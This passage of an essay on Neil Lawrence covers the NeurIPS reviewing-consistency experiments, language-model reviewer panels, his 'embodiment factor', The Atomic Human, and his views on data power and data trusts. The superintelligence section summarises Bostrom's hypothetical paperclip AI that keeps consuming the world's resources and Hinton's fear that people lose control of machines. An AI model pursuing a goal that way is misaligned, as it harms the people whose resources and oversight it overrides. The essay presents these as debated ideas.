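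### What goes into a score

In 2021 Cortes and Lawrence returned to the data with a model of the reviewers' scores:

score = paper quality + reviewer offset + individual opinion

Cortes and Lawrence modelled each review score as the sum of three parts: the paper's quality, which all its reviewers agree on; the reviewer's offset, which is how generous or harsh they are towards every paper; and individual opinion, which is the reviewer's particular view of that paper. They assumed that each part follows a bell curve, so the scores form a Gaussian process in which two scores vary together if they share a paper or a reviewer. This let them estimate the offsets and subtract them, a step known as calibration. About half of the variation in the calibrated scores was individual opinion.

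They then simulated conferences with scores of this kind and found that a lot of inconsistency is to be expected. If half of each score is opinion and three reviewers read each paper, the average scores from two committees will have a correlation of 0.75, where 1 would be perfect agreement. If each committee accepts its top quarter of papers, it will accept about 64% of the papers the other accepts. Many papers score close to the acceptance line, where a small difference in opinion is enough to change the decision.

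But 64% is at the top of the range that Lawrence's estimate allows, and the real committees agreed less than this: their average scores had a correlation of only 0.55. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, calculate that individual opinion must vary 2.45 times as much as quality to produce that correlation with three reviewers. By that calculation, opinion makes up about 70% of a calibrated score.

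A likely explanation is that reviewers of the same paper talk to each other and move their scores closer together. A model that uses only the final scores will count some of this convergence as agreement about quality. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) warns of the same problem with scores from ICLR, another large machine learning conference. Cortes and Lawrence's "half" may therefore be too low.

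### Were the accepted papers the better ones?

Cortes and Lawrence warn that two committees can agree and still be wrong, because they can share a prejudice that the model counts as quality. They turned to citations as an outside measure seven years after the conference.

Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between calibrated scores and citations was 0.051, with a standard error of 0.049, which is indistinguishable from zero. Cortes and Lawrence also traced what happened to 680 of the rejected papers, and among these, papers with higher scores did tend to have more citations. They concluded that the reviewing had been good at identifying weak papers but bad at identifying strong ones. That fits Price's coin-toss model better than his lottery with a few certain winners.

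The evidence on accepted papers is weaker than it looks because they all had fairly high scores, and a correlation is harder to detect when one of the quantities barely varies. Citations also measure attention, which depends on fashion and on who the authors are. Still, a score that does not predict which of 414 papers people will cite is a poor basis for choosing the highlights of a conference. AISTATS missed one such highlight, Lawrence's own deep Gaussian process paper, and recognised it only in hindsight.

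Cortes and Lawrence suggested improvements to reviewing but warned against trying to remove its subjective element. Their main advice was that the field should give less weight to "top-tier" publications when it judges individual researchers. Price had reached much the same view about hiring and tenure within days of the conference.

### The 2021 repeat

The program chairs of NeurIPS 2021 repeated the experiment, when the conference had more than five times as many submissions as in 2014. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer et al., 2023) reports almost the same result.

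| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 1,678 | 9,122 |
| Papers compared | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |

The 2021 committees disagreed on 23.0% of papers, compared with the 35.1% expected by chance. The slightly lower rate than in 2014 probably doesn't reflect an improvement. Huang points out that 118 of the 882 papers were withdrawn from both committees by their authors, and the published figure counts these as agreements. Without them, the committees disagreed on 26.6%. The larger sample also makes the estimate of "half" much more precise. By Huang's calculation, an independent committee would have kept between 43% and 55% of the accepted papers.

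The repeat also supports Cortes and Lawrence's doubts about whether committees can identify the best work. Each committee chose between 25 and 29 of the duplicated papers for a talk or a spotlight, the conference's marks of distinction, but only three papers were on both lists.

Beygelzimer and colleagues' analysis suggests that accepting fewer papers would make the process more arbitrary, as Langford had argued. More reviews per paper would help. In Arbuzov and colleagues' simulation, a paper that belongs just below the top 3% gets in 74% of the time with three reviews and 90% of the time with eight. But eight reviews take nearly three times as many hours, and NeurIPS received 30,709 submissions in 2026.

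No conference appears to have run a comparable test since 2021. In October 2026, Huang counted the 2014 and 2021 experiments as the only direct measurements. Huang used ICLR's public scores for 2017 to 2025, instead of a second committee, to estimate that a fresh set of reviewers would reverse 20% to 25% of decisions, with no clear trend over time. When Huang checked the method against the 2021 experiment, it somewhat overstated how consistent committees were.

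The newest experiments test the use of AI in reviewing. ICML randomly assigned some of its 2026 reviewers to one of two policies, which either banned language models or allowed limited use of them. Kim and colleagues found that the policy had almost no effect on decisions. NeurIPS designed a 2026 trial to compare unaided reviewers with reviewers who can consult a language model. Neither trial measures how often a second committee would decide differently.

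AI reviewers make Cortes and Lawrence's warning about consistency more pressing. *APRES* (2026), which describes a system for evaluating and revising papers, reports that committees of language models can be considerably more consistent than the human committees of 2014 and 2021. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Mueller (2026) tested panels of up to eight models on 1,404 conference submissions and found that their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers. Eight models together scored papers only about as well as three people, and they missed at least a third of the weaknesses human reviewers raised.

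## What does he argue about AI in public?

Lawrence's public argument about AI has changed little in ten years. He thinks human and machine intelligence are so different that it makes little sense to picture a powerful computer as a cleverer person, and that doing so distracts people from what companies can already do with software and personal data. He bases the first claim on comparing how fast people and computers process information with how fast they can communicate it.

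### The embodiment factor

In 1995 Jean-Dominique Bauby, the editor-in-chief of the French magazine *Elle*, had a stroke that paralysed almost his whole body but left his mind intact. He could still move his left eye. A helper went through the alphabet, starting with the most common letters in French, and Bauby blinked at the one he wanted. Working four hours a day for ten months, he dictated a memoir, *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly*.

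In his talk notes *Mind and Machine Intelligence*, Lawrence calculates how fast Bauby could communicate. A bit is the information gained by learning the result of one coin toss. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that an average English word carries about 12 bits. Bauby needed two minutes for each word, so he communicated at 6 bits a minute. A TEDx speaker talking at 160 words a minute communicates about 2,000, while computers exchange billions. Lawrence concludes that everybody is locked in to some extent, because people can communicate little of what goes on in their heads.

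In his 2017 paper, Lawrence turned this into a ratio:

embodiment factor = compute power / communication bandwidth

| | Computer | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Compute power (calculations per second) | 10 billion | 1 billion billion |
| Communication (bits per second) | 1 billion | 100 |
| Embodiment factor | 10 | 10¹⁶ |

The figure for human computing power is an estimate of what a computer would need to simulate a brain, and Lawrence has also used an estimate a thousand times lower. The talk notes contain a bigger slip. They put the time a person would need to communicate one second's computation at 15 billion years, assuming that the Met Office's weather computer matches a brain and does 16 billion billion calculations a second. That speed is nearly 500 times what the 2017 paper gives for the world's fastest computer. Using the paper's estimate for the brain, the time would be about a billion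 years. The gap between people and computers is still enormous on any of these figures.

Lawrence compares a person to a Formula 1 car with bicycle wheels, which has huge power but hardly any grip. He compares a computer to a go-kart, which has a small engine and tyres to match.

To explain how people manage with so little bandwidth, he then retells a scene that the playwright Beau Willimon described to him. A man comes home to find his partner sitting in silence. He goes to the kitchen to make her favourite hot drink, and when she hears the kettle boil she bursts into tears, because she realises he knows that her mother has died. They have exchanged almost no information, but each has a detailed mental model of the other. Lawrence argues that people developed such models, including models of themselves, because they couldn't share their thoughts directly. A computer can copy its state to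 another, so he thinks the two kinds of intelligence have different foundations.

He also speculates that consciousness may have arisen from this limit on communication. A high embodiment factor can't explain that much, because it distinguishes animals from computers but not people from cats, which also compute far more than they can communicate.

### *The Atomic Human* and its critics

Lawrence (2024) developed these ideas into a book for general readers, *The Atomic Human*. The title refers to the ancient Greek idea of the atom as something that can't be cut. Each time a computer takes over a human ability, it cuts away part of what people thought made them special, and Lawrence asks whether any part will remain.

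Lawrence argues that people are vulnerable because they die, can be betrayed and can lose their reputations. In an episode of *Skin in the game*, a podcast from the investment firm Hg, apparently recorded in late 2025, he says that devoting time to a cause means something because life is short, and that a machine makes no such sacrifice. He adds that readers are entitled to their own conclusions.

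Reviews of *The Atomic Human* were mostly favourable, judging by the extracts on Lawrence's web page about the book. Matthew Syed of *The Sunday Times* was "gripped" by the idea that everyone is locked in, and Stuart Jeffries of *The Spectator* thought the book one of the best yet on AI's benefits and dangers. Lawrence chose these extracts, but he also answers two less favourable reviewers. One of them, Adam Rutherford of *The Guardian*, wanted more diverse voices. Lawrence largely accepted this, though he thought the book had more of them than Rutherford acknowledged.

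In a 2024 review, Brian Clegg gave Lawrence's book *The Atomic Human* four stars out of five, but called it "a real curate's egg" and disliked the storytelling. Lawrence replied that he had mixed his stories on purpose, to encourage readers to think for themselves instead of telling them what will happen. Publishers Weekly was harsher, calling the book a "muddled inquiry" that spends pages on Eisenhower's decision to invade Normandy and then barely develops the comparison with AI.

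Lewis (2024), in *Will AI redefine what it means to be human?*, objects that Lawrence forgets that people drive their own history. He wants a defence of human beings that doesn't describe them as fragile and limited. Clegg thinks a better image than the atom would be the "god of the gaps", the idea that God explains whatever science has not yet explained. But Lawrence's human core is vulnerability rather than an ability, so it doesn't shrink whenever machines improve, as that comparison implies. For the same reason, we can't use it to judge how capable machines can become.

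### Superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI might far outperform people at nearly every intellectual task and pursue goals that threaten human survival. Lawrence dismisses such predictions as "hooey" in his own book. He has three main objections.

Lawrence argues that intelligence only makes sense relative to a task. If two agents have the same goal and information, he calls the one that achieves it with fewer resources more intelligent. For example, the direct route to a ball in the next garden is the intelligent one, unless the neighbour is angry and likely to cause trouble. His slides for a 2025 lecture in *The Atomic Human* (Lawrence, 2025) use an "Artificial General Vehicle" as an analogy for artificial general intelligence (AGI). No vehicle is best for every journey, and he thinks no intelligence can be best for every task. But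 Bostrom's argument doesn't require an intelligence that is best for every task, just as a car and an aeroplane don't have to be best for every journey to beat a walker, between them, on almost any long one.

Lawrence also argues that uncertainty limits intelligence. Small errors in a weather forecast grow until extra computing power no longer helps, and the same happens to any plan that depends on predicting a complicated world. Progress in machine intelligence must therefore level off at some point, though he agrees with Bostrom that this point is probably far above human intelligence.

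His third objection concerns goals. Bostrom imagines an AI told to make a million paperclips. It can never be completely certain that it has finished, so it keeps consuming the world's resources. Lawrence replies that a truly intelligent agent would respond to uncertainty by waiting, and that even the simplest person balances many conflicting goals. Bostrom answers that skill in reaching a goal does not make the goal sensible. A single-minded machine could be extremely effective, and it would be just as dangerous if people refused to call it intelligent.

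Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, draws the opposite conclusion from the same gap in communication speed. Since 2023 he has argued that digital intelligence may be better than biological intelligence. Many copies of one model can each learn from different data, then share the changes to their internal connections so that every copy gains what the others learned. A human teacher has to put knowledge into sentences, and each pupil has to rebuild it from them. Hinton therefore expects machines to surpass people, and fears that people may lose control of them.

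This reply doesn't refute Lawrence's claim that human and machine intelligence work differently, which Hinton accepts, or his account of how people understand each other. But machines could work differently from us and still overtake us. In Lawrence's own analogy, the machine is a go-kart that lacks only a bigger engine, meaning more computing power, and engineers have been adding it. By the figures in his 2017 paper, the fastest supercomputer had about a thirtieth of the computing power of a brain. The fastest ones now exceed his estimate for the brain.

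Some other steps in his argument depended on what computers couldn't do, and these have aged badly. In the talk notes, he says a computer cannot understand the six-word story "For sale: baby shoes, never worn" because it can't model the human experience behind it. The 2017 paper describes learning algorithms as ignorant of context and capable only of quick reactions. By late 2026, chatbots could easily explain the story, and AI agents could often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that in October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in theoretical computer science, along with a version that proof-checking software can verify. Lawrence's point about data has lasted better, since language models still train on far more text than anyone could read.

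He has partly revised his view. On the Hg podcast, he called language models "human analogue machines". An analogue computer has parts that behave like something in the world. The MONIAC, for example, used flowing water to represent money moving through an economy. Lawrence thinks the internal states of language models correspond in a similar way to states in human heads, and that the models can therefore handle concepts such as beauty, which people recognise but struggle to define.

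Language models weaken one of Lawrence's arguments against Bostrom. He had suggested that a machine might need human limits on communication to acquire emotional intelligence. Language models don't have those limits, but they learned to imitate a good deal of emotional intelligence from text written by people who do.

Lawrence still dismisses superintelligence, and told Hg that "pretty much no one" in his field believes in it. That is an exaggeration. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047.

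### Power over data

Lawrence is more persuasive about dangers that don't depend on machines becoming cleverer than people. In *Beware the Rise of the Digital Oligarchy*, a longer version of an article for *The Guardian*, Lawrence (2015) compares today's internet companies to the Bank of St George in Genoa. The bank became one of Europe's most powerful institutions by accumulating other people's money, and internet companies accumulate other people's data. But Columbus, who banked there, clearly owned his money and could withdraw it, whereas internet users couldn't withdraw their data. Lawrence worried "less about the machines, and more about the humans" who would control this information. He asked for a right to delete data and for explanations of automated recommendations. European law has since given people a right to erasure, with exceptions. When he wrote the article, he was advising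 CitizenMe, a start-up that promised users more control over their data.

In the 2017 paper, Lawrence explains how this power might work without anyone intending harm. Psychologists often distinguish fast, unconscious thought (System 1) from slow, conscious thought (System 2). Lawrence calls the software behind advertisements and news feeds "System Zero" because it acts on people beneath both. It tests variations on millions of users and keeps whatever gets the most clicks. People who click on articles that confirm their prejudices get more such articles. The software serves their impulses but doesn't account for who they would like to be. Lawrence cites evidence that digital records can predict private traits, but no measurements of how much such feeds change people's minds.

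He also worries about decisions that nobody answers for. On the Hg podcast, he describes planning code with an AI assistant that named "AI Assistants" as the plan's author. He objected because he would have to answer for any mistakes, even if the assistant had written most of the lines. This accountability matters little for most research code, but a great deal for decisions about medicine, law or money. He says a machine may well make the better decision but can never be held to account for it.

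That depends on whether the person who signs off a decision can check it, not on how capable machines are. Lawrence's own work on large software systems suggests that often nobody can. His claim that accountability requires human vulnerability is also too strong, since courts can fine a company, which has no body and needn't die. He concedes that a business can let its owners escape the consequences of what they do.

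He sees a related problem in security. Secure software keeps instructions separate from the data they process, so a stranger who supplies data can't control the computer. Machine learning breaks that separation because the data determine what the program does. *Neil Lawrence's Talks* (Lawrence, 2026) lists a talk that connects AI security with bandwidth. He also has a commercial interest in the subject through Trent AI.

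### Data trusts

Lawrence's main remedy for concentrated power over data is the data trust, a legal arrangement in which trustees manage data rights on behalf of the people who hold them. He proposed it in *Data trusts could allay our privacy fears* (The Guardian, June 2016). His model was the nineteenth-century land society. After the Reform Act of 1832, men needed freehold land to vote, and few could afford a large plot. Members of a land society bought land together and divided it among themselves. Lawrence's own house stands on land bought this way.

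He worked out the details with the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix in 2019. *Bottom-up data Trusts* starts from the rights that European data protection law gives each person, such as the right to ask a company to erase their data. One person using these rights has little influence on a large company. People would therefore pool their rights in a trust, whose terms would set out which uses of their data they accept. Trustees would exercise the rights for the members, negotiate with companies or researchers, and legally owe the members undivided loyalty. A patients' trust might, for instance, give a university access to medical records and refuse an insurer. People could choose among many trusts and move if they changed their minds.

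Lawrence's earlier articles had called for better forms of data ownership, but he and Delacroix later rejected ownership as unlikely and inadequate. They compared personal data to a river, where what one landowner does affects everybody downstream. A person who shares genetic data, for example, also reveals something about their children.

They acknowledged practical problems, including how to attract members, how members would leave and how trusts would work across different legal systems. A trust would also need enough members for a large company to take it seriously, and somebody would have to pay the trustees.

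The Data Trusts Initiative, which grew out of this work, backed three pilots in 2022. The organisers of one, for the Devon fishing town of Brixham, planned to ask residents how data could help with health, the environment and the town's development (University of Cambridge, 2022). The second, Born in Scotland, was to look after data from a study of pregnancy and childhood. The third was the General Practice Data Trust (University of Cambridge, *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?*, 2023).

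The pilots' achievements seem modest. In a July 2023 paper listed in the University of Warwick's *Research Outputs*, Born in Scotland was still examining how a data trust might work in health research. None of these accounts describes trustees negotiating with a company on behalf of members, which is the part of the idea that most needs testing.

### DeepMind and the NHS

Lawrence proposed data trusts in response to a deal in which the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had shared the records of up to 1.6 million patients with DeepMind, the company that later funded his Cambridge chair. In a May 2016 Guardian article, *Google's NHS deal does not bode well for the future of data-sharing*, he complained that the true scale of the arrangement had emerged only through a leaked document. He wanted researchers to use patients' data, and hoped to do so himself, but objected to "backroom deals".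 He argued that privacy concerns gave companies an excuse to work in secret and then market the results without outside scrutiny, and that nobody would accept drug trials on those terms.

A month later he added that patients had no direct say, because the hospital relied on implied consent and didn't have to tell them about the deal. The hospital and DeepMind replaced the agreement that November. In July 2017 Britain's data protection regulator found that the Royal Free had failed to comply with the law.

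Lawrence took up his DeepMind-funded chair in 2019 and does not seem to have publicly discussed how the gift affects his independence. He has continued to criticise large technology companies and to call AGI nonsense, although building AGI is DeepMind's stated aim. This is some evidence that he still speaks freely despite the funding, but he made his sharpest public criticism of DeepMind itself before he took the post.

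### Recent statements

In August 2025, Lawrence said on the BBC's *The Life Scientific* that people should learn to embrace AI while remaining sceptical, particularly about the use of their data and the power of the digital oligarchy. He was blunter on the Hg podcast, where he called technology chief executives "eminently unqualified" to talk about AGI and said they promote the idea to protect businesses that are ripe for disruption. He worries that small firms will stop trying to solve their own problems if they hear that superintelligence will soon make those problems irrelevant.

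He also rejects predictions that AI will leave people without jobs. He argues that human attention will remain scarce and that people will stay interested in what other people do. This is a reason to expect some human work to survive, but it doesn't show that there will be enough work for everyone or that the work will pay well.

Lawrence defends European data protection law, which many people in the industry dislike. He thinks it correctly identifies decisions that a human should take responsibility for, but that it is poorly implemented. He also wants governments and companies to listen to the public. At the public discussions he has helped to organise, people consistently ask for better healthcare, education, social care and security, which he says technology has consistently failed to deliver.

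Lawrence discussed the doomsday headlines on The Health Foundation's podcast, but he does not seem to have taken a side in writing on the 2026 calls to slow AI development. He thinks talk of superintelligence serves the big companies, so he would probably distrust such calls when they come from those companies' leaders. But he could support some of the same rules for other reasons, because he has wanted outside scrutiny of powerful AI companies since 2016.
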